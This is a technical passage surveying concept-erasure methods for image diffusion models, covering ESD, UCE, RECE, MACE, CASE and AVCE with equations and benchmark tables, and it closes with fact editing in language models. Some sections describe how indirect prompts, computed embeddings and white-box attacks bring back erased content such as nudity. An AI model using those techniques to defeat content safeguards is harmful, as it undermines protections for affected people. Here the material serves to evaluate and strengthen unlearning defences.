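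These figures depend heavily on the set-up. When Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied ESD to the same ten classes in *SalUn*, a classifier recognised a church in only 1.4 per cent of the pictures. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) again found that churches survived. The variant names are also not always used consistently. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all the parameters, but Gandikota and colleagues defined it differently.

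A larger $\eta$ also worsened ESD-u's FID on everyday captions, from 13.7 with $\eta=1$ to 17.3 with $\eta=3$. The original model had an FID of 14.5.

ESD's formula only needs two predictions to subtract, so it can use the velocities that newer image models predict instead of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes such a version, with an added term that weakens the target's attention maps. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) had called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, arguing that the model's noise schedule disrupts the denoising path ESD relies on, but this objection applies at most to the original recipe.

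### Naming a substitute

ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw. Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, asks the developer for an anchor, a broader or similar concept that takes the target's place. For the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat the anchor is "cat", and the main loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{cat}},t)]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{Grumpy Cat}},t)\rVert\big]$$

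where $w_t$ weights the noise steps. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the first prediction as a constant, so "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the other way round. If the model predicts 0.5 for Grumpy Cat and 0.4 for a cat, the target is 0.4, and guidance leads to an ordinary cat.

The anchor's prediction comes from the model being trained, which saves the memory a frozen copy would need. This is safe only if the model's predictions for "cat" stay the same, and training on "Grumpy Cat" can also change those predictions because the two prompts share a word. Kumari and colleagues therefore add ordinary training on 1,000 cat pictures, which the model itself generates. Training takes about five minutes per concept.

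A more direct variant pairs the caption "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and applies the usual training loss. It learned more slowly and did worse on Nemo and R2D2. Matching the model's own prediction probably helps because that prediction varies less than randomly drawn noise.

The same loss can stop a model from copying a training picture. The target is the caption that triggers the copy, and the anchors are rewordings that produce different pictures. When Kumari and colleagues trained the whole U-Net, the share of near-copies across eight such captions fell from 60.1 to 0.3 per cent.

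*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, an empty "null" concept. The target is then the prediction without a prompt (0.2 in the Van Gogh example), which is also ESD's target when $\eta=0$.

### A mismatched concept and a mask

SalUn needs no carefully chosen anchor. It trains the prediction for the target class, say "airplane", to match the prediction for a different class, and adds ordinary training on the data to keep. Its distinctive part is a mask on the weights. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the ordinary training error on the forget set and update only the weights whose gradient is at least as large as the median, which is half of them:

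$$m=\mathbb 1\big(|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}}(\theta_o;\mathcal D_f)|\ge\gamma\big)$$

Here $\theta_o$ are the original weights, $\gamma$ is the median, and $m$ is 1 for weights that training may change and 0 for the others.

To check that the choice of weights mattered, Fan and colleagues repeated the training with a random mask of the same kind. The model then sometimes produced noise for "airplane", and its pictures of other classes got worse. A model retrained without airplanes had produced clear pictures of other things for that label, so they take the noise as a sign of too much forgetting. The evidence is sample pictures, but it agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding for CLIP that changing a poorly chosen layer could remove the target while damaging much else.

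### Two-level optimisation

All these methods except ESD add a retain loss to the forget loss, and the two can pull the weights in opposite directions. Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* while removing airplanes from a model trained on small images. With a plain weighted sum of the two losses, the updates tended to alternate between them, lowering one while raising the other.

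Their method, EraseDiff, uses a mismatched concept much as SalUn does but states the task on two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\phi\ \mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\phi)$$

Among all the weights that forget as well as possible, the developer wants those that keep the most. Solving this exactly would be too slow. In each round, EraseDiff instead copies the model, trains the copy on the forget loss for a few steps, and measures the gap $g$ between the model's forget loss and the copy's. It then moves the model against the direction

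$$\delta=\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_t\nabla g,\qquad \lambda_t=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{a_t-\nabla g\cdot\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\Big\}$$

where $a_t$ is the least progress on forgetting that the developer will accept. Suppose $\nabla g$ has length 1 and $a_t$ is 0.1. If the product of the two gradients is 0.3, the retain step already reduces the gap enough and $\lambda_t$ is zero. If the product is $-0.5$, the retain step would undo some forgetting, so $\lambda_t$ rises to 0.6, just enough to restore progress of 0.1.

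In the airplane test, the updates were mostly aligned with both gradients. Wu and colleagues also proved that where the procedure converges, neither loss can fall without the other rising. The balance may still be a poor one, and balancing the two losses can't make up for a poor target.

Alberti and colleagues tried to make a face model forget individual training pictures. The model took no prompts, so there was no other concept to use as the target, and they ran EraseDiff with random noise instead. To test forgetting, they added noise to each face, had the model remove it, and scored how closely the result resembled the original. They averaged the scores over six faces.

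| Model | FID (lower is better) | Likeness to the forgotten face |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 0.87 |
| Training on the other faces only | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 334.3 | 0.02 |
| EraseDiff, noise target | 117.8 | 0.19 |
| SISS | 25.1 | 0.36 |

SISS, the paper's own method, combines ordinary training on the data to keep with gradient ascent on the face to be forgotten, and keeps the ascent gradient about a tenth as large as the gradient from ordinary training. It reduced the likeness less than EraseDiff did but left the pictures intact. Training only on the other faces did not change the likeness within the 60 steps, and *ReTrack* (2025) reports that such training often fails even after many more steps.

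Shirkavand and colleagues reverse the two levels, making restoring quality the inner problem and unlearning the outer one. Their method is for models that a developer has shrunk and must retrain to restore their quality. They also found that leaving a style out of the retraining data didn't remove it from the model, especially when the small model learned by imitating the original.

### SPARE and what happens inside the model

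Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, train a model to imitate its own earlier self, which is called self-distillation. For the target prompt, the model should predict what the original would have predicted for a substitute. For every other prompt in the retain set, it should predict what the original predicted for that same prompt:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_f\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c_{\text{sub}},t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{target}},t)\rVert^2+\lambda_r\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c_r,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_r,t)\rVert^2$$

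Here $\theta^*$ is the original weights. All changes go into a small LoRA adapter, and switching it off gives the original model's prediction, so a second copy is unnecessary. Mola and colleagues also offer a mask like SalUn's, but they got their main benchmark scores without it. In shorter runs on ten styles, the removal success rate was 100 per cent with the mask and 98.4 per cent without it, so most of the benefit seems to come from the loss.

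How quickly the model stopped producing gas pumps depended heavily on the substitute. A classifier found no gas pumps after 350 training steps when the substitute was "truck", but still found them in 42 per cent of pictures after 500 steps when it was "chain saw". Of the nine substitutes, trucks were the closest to gas pumps by FID and chain saws the furthest, but for the other seven, distance matched removal speed only loosely.

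The choice of noise steps to train on can also affect how well a model unlearns. Mola and colleagues switched prompts midway through generation and found that the model fixed an apple's colour in the first few steps but could still turn a fox into a dog halfway through. They then trained only on the noise steps where the target and its substitute diverge. After 50 training steps, the old style remained in 31 per cent of pictures on average across seven pairs of styles, compared with 37 per cent when noise steps were drawn from the whole range. The targeted steps did worse for two of the seven pairs.

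One experiment by Mola and colleagues bears on how separate output losses and attention edits are. They trained a model to replace "gas pump" with "garbage truck" and compared its cross-attention maps for the words "gas pump" with those of the original model. The words were linked to the parts of the picture showing a pump before training and to the parts showing a truck afterwards. The maps already differed at the first denoising step, before the picture showed anything recognisable. The researchers conclude that the altered cross-attention is the main cause of the change in the pictures.

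The first step is the important part of this evidence, because once a truck has appeared, attention to it might be a result of the change rather than its cause. But the evidence covers only one pair of concepts, and Mola and colleagues don't say which layers their adapter changed. An attention map depends on queries from the picture as well as keys from the text, so a change to earlier layers can alter the map even if every cross-attention weight stays the same. A more direct test would be to put the original cross-attention weights back into the trained model and see whether gas pumps return.

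If the conclusion holds more widely, a loss on the finished prediction can end up changing the information the model takes from a particular word, as an attention edit does deliberately. The loss would then have the same weakness as the edit, because a prompt without the word avoids the change.

### How the failures look

If the model produces noise or smeared texture for the target prompt, training has destroyed the prediction without replacing it. Gradient ascent and random-noise targets usually cause this. A fixed target doesn't guarantee clean pictures, as SalUn's random mask showed. For cases where only the forget set is available, *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) restrains gradient ascent with a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.

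If the model produces a clear picture of the wrong thing, the cause is probably the choice of target. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated, which is unsurprising because the loss only pushes the model away from the concept, without specifying a replacement. Anchors avoid this problem, but the same paper reports that their effect spreads to nearby concepts. Kumari and colleagues also found that removing Van Gogh slightly degraded pictures in the style of Monet. In a related failure, the model keeps the object but loses its typical details, such as the crosses on a church.

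The third failure is that the model still draws the target when a prompt suggests it without naming it, so any test that uses the target's name will miss the problem. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. They could remove that phrase too once they had found it, but a developer can't list every such phrase in advance. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* shows the same leakage for objects. A model trained with ESD to forget "horse" drew no horse when the prompt named the animal, but drew one when the prompt mentioned a jockey. The model still drew donkeys properly, so it would have passed an ordinary test of removal and retention.

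### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training addresses this leakage by searching automatically for the phrases that cause it. The developer alternates between two steps. First, a search finds a prompt, or a vector used in place of one, that makes the current model produce the erased concept. Then the developer trains the model to erase the concept under that prompt too. Over many rounds, this covers prompts that nobody thought to list.

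AdvUnlearn and STEREO are the best-known examples. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes AdvUnlearn as ESD plus a penalty for departing from the original model on a retain set. AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it changed the text encoder instead of the U-Net, but users with the model's files can undo that change by restoring the original encoder.

The repeated search makes this training slower than plain ESD, but the damage to related concepts is a bigger problem. A prompt that leads to a horse without naming it, through saddles, fields or a four-legged shape, may share most of its content with prompts for donkeys and zebras. Training the model to resist that prompt also changes how it draws those animals. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, STEREO almost stopped indirect prompts from producing the target, but it reduced the model's ability to draw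 closely related concepts by more than three quarters. A developer might accept that loss when removing nudity, but removing one painter's style could also remove much of a school of painting.

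## Editing the cross-attention layers of an image model

Training on predicted noise takes hundreds of updates, and adversarial training takes many more. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) instead computes new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers in one calculation. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCE took 1.2 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 3,720 seconds for ESD. Most of UCE's failures also come from this calculation, and later methods mostly try to fix one or another of them.

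### Deriving the edit

The developer starts with the text encoder's vector, or embedding, for each target concept ($c_i$), for the guide concept that will take its place ($g_i$), and for each concept to preserve ($r_j$). For an artist's name the guide might be "art", and for nudity an empty prompt. If $W^{o}$ is the old key or value matrix of one layer, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W^{o}g_i\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\lVert Wr_j-W^{o}r_j\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{o}\rVert^2$$

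As in the earlier horse-and-cow edit, the three terms cover removal, retention and closeness to the old weights. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W^{o}g_i)c_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_j(W-W^{o})r_jr_j^{\top}+\lambda_2(W-W^{o})=0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side gives

$$W=W^{o}\Big(\sum_i g_ic_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_j r_jr_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I\Big)M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_j r_jr_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I$$

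where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse of $M$ always exists when $\lambda_2$ is positive. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, wrote the objective with only the first two terms and made $M$ invertible by adding one preserved vector along each coordinate axis. With a suitable scale those vectors add up to $\lambda_2I$, so the two versions are the same. $M$ depends only on the embeddings, so the developer can invert it once and use the result for the keys and values of every layer.

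A rearrangement makes the effect of the edit easier to see. The first bracket differs from $M$ only by $\sum_i(g_i-c_i)c_i^{\top}$, so for any embedding $x$, listed or not,

$$Wx=W^{o}x+\sum_i s_i(x)\,W^{o}(g_i-c_i),\qquad s_i(x)=c_i^{\top}M^{-1}x$$

The edit adds the guide's output and subtracts the target's, both scaled by a number $s_i(x)$. Ideally, $s_i(x)$ would be 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, but it is linear in $x$, so it can't jump from 1 to 0 between two nearby embeddings.

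### A two-dimensional example

Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every embedding is its own output, and set $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$. The target is $(1,0)$, say "horse", and the guide is $(0,1)$, "cow". If the only preserved concept is the cow itself, then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&1.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The cow stays at $(0,1)$, and the horse moves to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, slightly short of the cow because the third term penalises the change.

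Now suppose the preserved concept is $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, perhaps "zebra", whose dot product with the horse is 0.8. The same formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.19&0.84\\0.81&0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

The horse reaches only $(0.19, 0.81)$, and the zebra moves to about $(0.66, 0.74)$ although it was on the preserved list. Most of the zebra's embedding is the horse's, so the two requirements conflict and the least-squares solution fully meets neither. Overlapping embeddings therefore weaken the removal and damage the related concept.

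The second column of the matrix shows a worse side effect. The cow, which is not on the preserved list this time, moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0.84, 0.16)$, so a prompt for a cow would now produce something close to a horse. Keeping the zebra in place requires another direction to supply what the horse direction no longer does, and in two dimensions only the cow direction is left. If the cow is added to the preserved list, it moves only to $(0.21, 0.79)$, but then the horse moves only to $(0.37, 0.63)$ and the zebra ends at $(0.42, 0.98)$.

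Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 numbers rather than two, so there is usually more room to edit one concept without changing others. UCE can work very well on concepts with little in common. Gandikota and colleagues tested it on the same ten object classes they had used for ESD, including gas pumps, French horns and churches. They removed one class at a time, with nothing on the preserved list. A classifier's average recognition rate for the removed class fell from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for ESD-u. Its rate for the other nine classes was 79.8 per cent, slightly above the original model's. For churches, which ESD-u had mostly failed to remove, the rate fell to 8.4 per cent. Artistic styles are much more alike than gas pumps and French horns, which may be why UCE damaged other styles so badly on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark.

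### Embeddings that nobody listed

The edit shifts an unlisted embedding $x$ only to the extent set by $s_i(x)$. If a word overlaps little with the target's name but still leads the model to the same picture, the edit hardly changes its effect. Such words need not be synonyms. According to *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), "rhodesian" and "birth" can trigger explicit content although neither word relates to nudity.

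Gong and colleagues found that they could calculate a suitable embedding directly. Their method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), first applies UCE and then looks for the vector $c'$ that makes the edited matrices produce the target's old outputs:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_l\lVert W_lc'-W^{o}_lc\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

where $l$ runs over all the key and value matrices and $c$ is the target's embedding. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution. In the first version of the example, with $\lambda=0$, the solution is $(11,-10)$. Eleven horses minus ten cows cancels the cow in the output and magnifies the 9 per cent of horse that the edit left behind. In a real model a single vector has to suit many matrices at once, so the match is only approximate, but it was good enough to make the edited model draw nude figures again.

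RECE then adds $c'$ to the targets, edits the model again and repeats the search. With $\lambda=0$, this process badly damaged pictures of unrelated things. A vector as long as $(11,-10)$ dominates the sums in $M$, so the next edit fits it at the expense of everything else. The penalty on the length of $c'$ prevents this. When erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the vectors from later rounds no longer produced nudity, and erasing them would only have harmed the model.

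On the same 4,703 prompts used to test ESD on nudity, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE took 3.4 seconds to run. It changed everyday pictures somewhat more than UCE did, with an FID of 2.82 against the original model's pictures, compared with 1.82 for UCE. RECE also resisted adversarial prompts better than UCE did, although two attacks that use the model's weights still succeeded about 65 per cent of the time.

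The choice of word also limits what the edit removes. When Gong and colleagues gave the original model the single word "nudity" 60 times, the detector counted 89 female body parts and one male, so an edit that starts from that word mainly targets female nudity. RECE reduced the female count on the test prompts from 204 to 8, but the male count only from 56 to 10.

The concept can also survive the edit through information in the vectors of other words. The text encoder is a transformer, so each word's vector contains some information from the words around it by the time the prompt reaches the U-Net. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still generated a puppy.

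Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) therefore first edits how the model processes the words around the target's name. In a prompt about an airplane, it maps the keys and values of the surrounding words to what they would have been if the prompt had said "sky" instead. It then trains a small LoRA module for 50 steps on eight generated pictures to suppress the name itself. The loss reduces attention to the name in the part of the picture where the object is, so this stage resembles Forget-Me-Not with a mask. Lu and colleagues tested ten object classes, using the class name and three synonyms for each. After UCE, a classifier still recognised the object in 13.5 per cent of pictures prompted with the class name and 23.2 per cent of those prompted with a synonym. After MACE, the figures were 8.5 and 10.5 per cent. Recognition of the other classes stayed above 97 per cent with both methods.

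### Many edits at once

Each target adds its own shift to every other embedding, and the shifts tend to add up. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, point out that text embeddings have a large component in common. Suppose that every embedding has length 1, that any two have a dot product of only 0.1, and that a developer sends $N$ targets to the same guide with $\lambda_2=0.1$ and nothing on the preserved list. For an embedding that nobody listed, the shifts then total

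$$\sum_i s_i(x)=\frac{0.1N}{0.1N+1}$$

which is 0.09 for one target, 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. The cheapest way to redirect a hundred artists is to redirect whatever their names have in common, and most other prompts contain it too.

A long preserved list counteracts this. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the FID on everyday captions was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 erased, it was 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their captions well. Even when erasing only ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to leave artists on neither list almost unaffected. Lu and colleagues also erased 100 styles with UCE but preserved only 100 other artists, and measured an FID of 77.7. The shorter preserved list probably explains much of the difference from 15.1.

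MACE removes many targets by training a separate module for each one and then merging the modules. Taking a weighted average of them works badly because they interfere with each other, so MACE finds the merged matrix by solving another least-squares problem. The matrix is fitted to reproduce each module's output for its own target while keeping the outputs for general captions. MACE also trains the modules mostly on later denoising steps. The early steps determine that the picture will contain a face and the later ones determine whose face it is, so changing only the later steps should make it possible to remove Bill Clinton and keep Bill Murray.

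These parts were tested by removing 100 celebrities from the model and keeping 100 others. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a face detector recognised the person.

| Version | Removed celebrities | Kept celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| With modules, simple average | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| With modules, least-squares merge | 18.7 | 61.8 |
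| Full MACE, trained mostly on later steps | 4.3 | 84.6 |

The closed-form edit alone left two thirds of the celebrities recognisable, so most of MACE's removal comes from the trained modules. The balance between removal and retention still worsened as the number of celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues expect problems with thousands. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* mentions EMCID, a method that combines self-distillation with closed-form updates and scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

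### Sparse edits for larger models

UCE often removes too little from Stable Diffusion XL, whose cross-attention has about 18 times as many key and value weights as that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Novello and Tonello attribute this to the third term of the objective, which penalizes the square of each weight's change. Changing one weight by 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while changing a hundred weights by 0.01 each adds only 0.01. UCE therefore spreads small changes across the whole matrix.

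Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of each weight:

$$\min_W\ \mathcal L_{\text{UCE}}(W)+\lambda\sum_{a,b}|w_{ab}|$$

This objective has no closed-form solution, but it is convex, so a simple iteration finds the best $W$. Each round takes a gradient descent step on the UCE objective, then moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero. A thousand rounds take under two minutes, and 80 to 90 per cent of the cross-attention weights end up at zero.

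On Stable Diffusion XL, a classifier still attributed the pictures from 86 per cent of Van Gogh prompts to him after UCE and 72 per cent after SPACE. Nudity fell further, from 61 test pictures with the original model to 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. Running the same number of rounds without the sparsity penalty did not remove Van Gogh's style, and neither did increasing the strength of UCE, so sparsity seems to be responsible for SPACE's better results.

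Novello and Tonello's suggestion that sparsity isolates the concept is less certain. SPACE penalises the weights rather than the changes to them, so it can delete weights that other prompts depend on. When SPACE removed Van Gogh, accuracy fell from 100 to 58 per cent for Picasso and from 98 to 74 for Warhol, whereas UCE left them at 98 and 96. On a second large model, strengthening the penalty steadily reduced nudity but also moved ordinary pictures further from the original model's. SPACE may therefore remove more of the concept partly because it weakens the prompt's influence in general.

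### Removing directions from the output

UCE, RECE and SPACE all start from embeddings, but a developer can never list every embedding that might lead to a concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), which starts from the cross-attention layers' outputs as the model generates an image.

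They first tested whether those outputs, called activations, are a better guide to a concept than embeddings. From six short phrases such as "painting by Van Gogh", they built two descriptions of each concept, one from the embeddings and one from the activations, and trained the same simple classifier on each. They then tested both classifiers on more varied prompts for the concept. The one trained on embeddings recognised 12 per cent of the prompts and the one trained on activations recognised 64 per cent, even when both had the same number of vectors to learn from.

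To make the edit, CASE runs the model on phrases for the target and on phrases for similar concepts to keep, and records each layer's activations. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then gives a small set of directions for the target and another for the concepts to keep. If $P_F$ and $P_R$ are the matrices that project a vector onto those two sets, the new weights are

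$$W\leftarrow EW,\qquad E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

$E$ does not change the part of a vector that lies in the span of the kept directions. From the rest of the vector, it removes the part that lies along the target's directions.

The important difference between CASE and UCE is the side on which the new matrix multiplies. UCE changes the response to particular inputs, so an input it didn't cover can still produce the old output. CASE removes directions from the value matrix's output for every prompt. Attention only averages values, so its result can't contain a direction that is missing from all of them. CASE also applies $E$ to the key matrix, which is harder to justify because the activations are averages of values, not keys.

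Moon and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing ten concepts one at a time. "Target" is the percentage of pictures generated from varied prompts in which a detector still found the removed concept. "Kept" is the detection rate for similar concepts, except for nudity, where it is a score for concepts with nearby embeddings.

| Concept removed | Measure | Original | UCE | MACE | CASE |
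|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter's style | Target | 65.5 | 37.2 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| | Kept | 63.6 | 14.0 | 45.4 | 60.1 |
| Cartoon character | Target | 85.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| | Kept | 66.3 | 48.2 | 33.7 | 59.8 |
| Celebrity | Target | 68.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| | Kept | 62.1 | 47.4 | 34.1 | 60.7 |
| Nudity | Target | 37.7 | 19.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| | Kept | 60.9 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 40.2 |

CASE protects similar styles, characters and people much better than UCE and MACE do, but it removes characters and celebrities less completely. A company that must never produce a certain person's face might still prefer UCE. When used to remove styles, UCE left the target style in more than a third of the target pictures and wiped out most of the other painters' styles. A developer who checked only image quality would have missed both failures, because UCE's FID on everyday captions was 13.5, almost the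 same as the original model's 13.2.

CASE's results depend on the phrases for concepts to keep. Without them, it removed the cartoon character Pikachu almost completely but damaged other characters badly, because the target's directions also included much of what makes a picture a cartoon. CASE used no such phrases for nudity, which probably explains the lower "kept" score there. It also used none when Moon and colleagues removed up to 100 styles together. As the number of removed styles rose from 1 to 100, the CLIP score of the styles they wanted to keep fell from 25.1 to 19.6 with CASE and from 25.4 to 17.3 with UCE. Working with outputs evidently reduces the damage that accumulates but doesn't prevent it.

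### Editing self-attention as well

A perfect edit of the cross-attention key and value matrices would still leave most of the U-Net unchanged. Even in Stable Diffusion XL, those matrices hold only 13.3 per cent of the U-Net's weights. The self-attention layers receive no text directly, so they can still complete a half-formed golf ball after the words "golf ball" have lost their effect.

Deng and colleagues tested for this with an audit that hardly involves the prompt. They took a picture of the removed object from the original model, added noise up to 60 per cent of the way through the noising process, and had the edited model remove the noise with an empty prompt. A classifier scored its confidence that the result showed the object, from 0 to 1. For ten objects removed together from Stable Diffusion XL, the score was 0.74 after MACE and 0.62 after STEREO, the adversarial training method.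 STEREO had the lowest score among the existing methods they audited.

AVCE edits both cross-attention and self-attention, then trains the model further. It first runs ten searches for vectors that lie far from the target's embedding but produce nearly the same predicted noise. It then combines these vectors into one that represents the target's weakest point. The cross-attention edit is a version of UCE that erases this combined vector, using an empty prompt as the guide. The edit also adds the directions found by the searches to $M$, which reduces the layer's response along them.

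For the self-attention edit, AVCE has to find the concept without a word to look up. It runs the model with and without the target's name and notes where in the picture the cross-attention output changes. The average of the self-attention inputs at those places, weighted by the size of the change, gives a vector $v$ that describes what the concept looks like to that layer. The new key and value matrices for a single concept are

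$$W\leftarrow W\,(I+\kappa\,vv^{\top})^{-1}$$

The edit divides the output for an input along $v$ by $1+\kappa\lVert v\rVert^2$ and leaves the output for an input at right angles to $v$ unchanged. It weakens a visual pattern wherever the pattern occurs, so it could also affect other objects that look similar.

Both edits are linear but the network is nonlinear, so AVCE finishes with 500 training steps that alternate between the cross-attention and self-attention layers. The losses push the predicted noise for the target towards the model's prediction without a prompt, and a retain term preserves behavior on neutral prompts. One loss is computed with the original cross-attention weights restored, so that the self-attention layers have to remove the concept on their own.

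After this, a classifier recognised the ten objects in 8.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 87.2 for the original model and 64.3 for MACE. The audit score fell to 0.18. The procedure takes about 15 minutes on Stable Diffusion XL for one concept and 17 for twenty. Deng and colleagues give results only for the three stages together, so the self-attention edit's contribution is unknown. They also trained with signals similar to the audit's, which gives AVCE an advantage over the other methods on this test. An object's outline may also survive 60 per cent noising, in which case even a model that had never seen the object might partly restore it.

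UCE and RECE both reached zero recognition in the same comparison, but only because the model collapsed. The FID rose from 11.9 to 37.4 with UCE and 35.7 with RECE, and the pictures no longer matched ordinary captions. Novello and Tonello found UCE too weak on this model, but they removed styles rather than objects, and UCE was also weak when Deng and colleagues removed five styles. Gandikota and colleagues had removed the same ten objects together from an older Stable Diffusion with hardly any damage. The strength of a UCE edit evidently depends on the combination of model, kind of concept and preserved list, so settings that suit one model may ruin another.

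### Models with joint attention

UCE's derivation requires a matrix whose only input is the prompt, and FLUX has no suitable one. A developer could apply the formula to the text tokens' own key and value matrices in the double-stream blocks, but after the first block those tokens have absorbed content from the picture, so there is no fixed $c_i$ to put into the formula. The single-stream blocks use the same matrices for text and image tokens, so an edit aimed at a word also changes how the model processes the picture.

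*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as suitable for any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It describes MACE as unsuitable for models that generate an image token by token, because MACE depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule.

Researchers have nevertheless run several of these methods on FLUX. Deng and colleagues removed ten objects from it and measured how often a classifier still recognised them.

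| Method on FLUX | Objects still recognised (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.5 | 11.1 |
| ESD | 86.2 | 13.0 |
| MACE | 79.8 | 13.6 |
| UCE | 77.4 | 14.9 |
| RECE | 75.7 | 14.5 |
| AVCE | 16.3 | 13.9 |

On FLUX, UCE and RECE failed in the opposite way from how they failed on Stable Diffusion XL. The model kept working, but it still generated most of the objects that the edits were meant to remove. This would be expected if the edits cover only some of the routes through which the prompt affects the image. However, a poor adaptation could have the same result, and Deng and colleagues don't explain how they adapted each method to FLUX. The adaptation matters for AVCE too, because AVCE edits cross-attention and self-attention separately and FLUX doesn't separate them.

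CASE should, in theory, be more likely to work in such a model, because it measures activations while the model runs and doesn't need a fixed vector for each word. Moon and colleagues used it to remove cartoon characters from FLUX.1-dev, without specifying any phrases for concepts to keep. CASE made the characters much rarer and left most of the other characters intact, whereas an edit based on embeddings left the targeted characters about as common as before at most settings. Moon and colleagues don't say which of FLUX's matrices they changed either. If they changed only those for text tokens, the picture tokens could still pass the character's features to one another.

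Methods such as ESD-x that train with a loss on the model's prediction don't need a fixed input, but ESD's 86.2 per cent on FLUX suggests that this doesn't guarantee removal. HiRM also gets around joint attention, by editing the text encoder, but such an edit is easy to undo.

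## Changing attention in a language model

A closed-form edit such as UCE has the same problem in a language model as in FLUX, because no matrix takes only the prompt as its input. The question about the bank customer's income and the model's answer form one sequence, and each layer applies the same key and value matrices to every token in it. The vector for her name also doesn't contain her income when it enters the first layer. Some layer has to add it, and the best-known methods for editing single facts, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, assume that the feed-forward layers do so. Methods that target attention in a language model, such as Attention Shifting and Attention Smoothing, use training instead of a formula.

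### Rewriting facts in the feed-forward layers

ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward part as a memory. When the model processes the last token of a person's name, a vector $k$ that identifies the person enters the matrix, and the output $Wk$ contains what the model knows about her. (Researchers call these vectors keys and values too, but they are not the keys and values of attention.) ROME finds a layer that matters for the fact, searches for an output $v$ that makes the model give a new answer, and computes

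$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ is the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over the vectors $x$ that enter the matrix on ordinary text. The new matrix sends $k$ exactly to $v$. It also shifts the output for any other vector $x$ by $v-Wk$ times $k^{\top}C^{-1}x/k^{\top}C^{-1}k$. ROME therefore has the same weakness as UCE: it disturbs whatever overlaps with its target, and the disturbances can add up over many edits.

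MEMIT edits many facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect the knowledge to be kept. WISE leaves the original matrix unchanged and stores the edits in a side memory, which the model uses when a question resembles an edited one.

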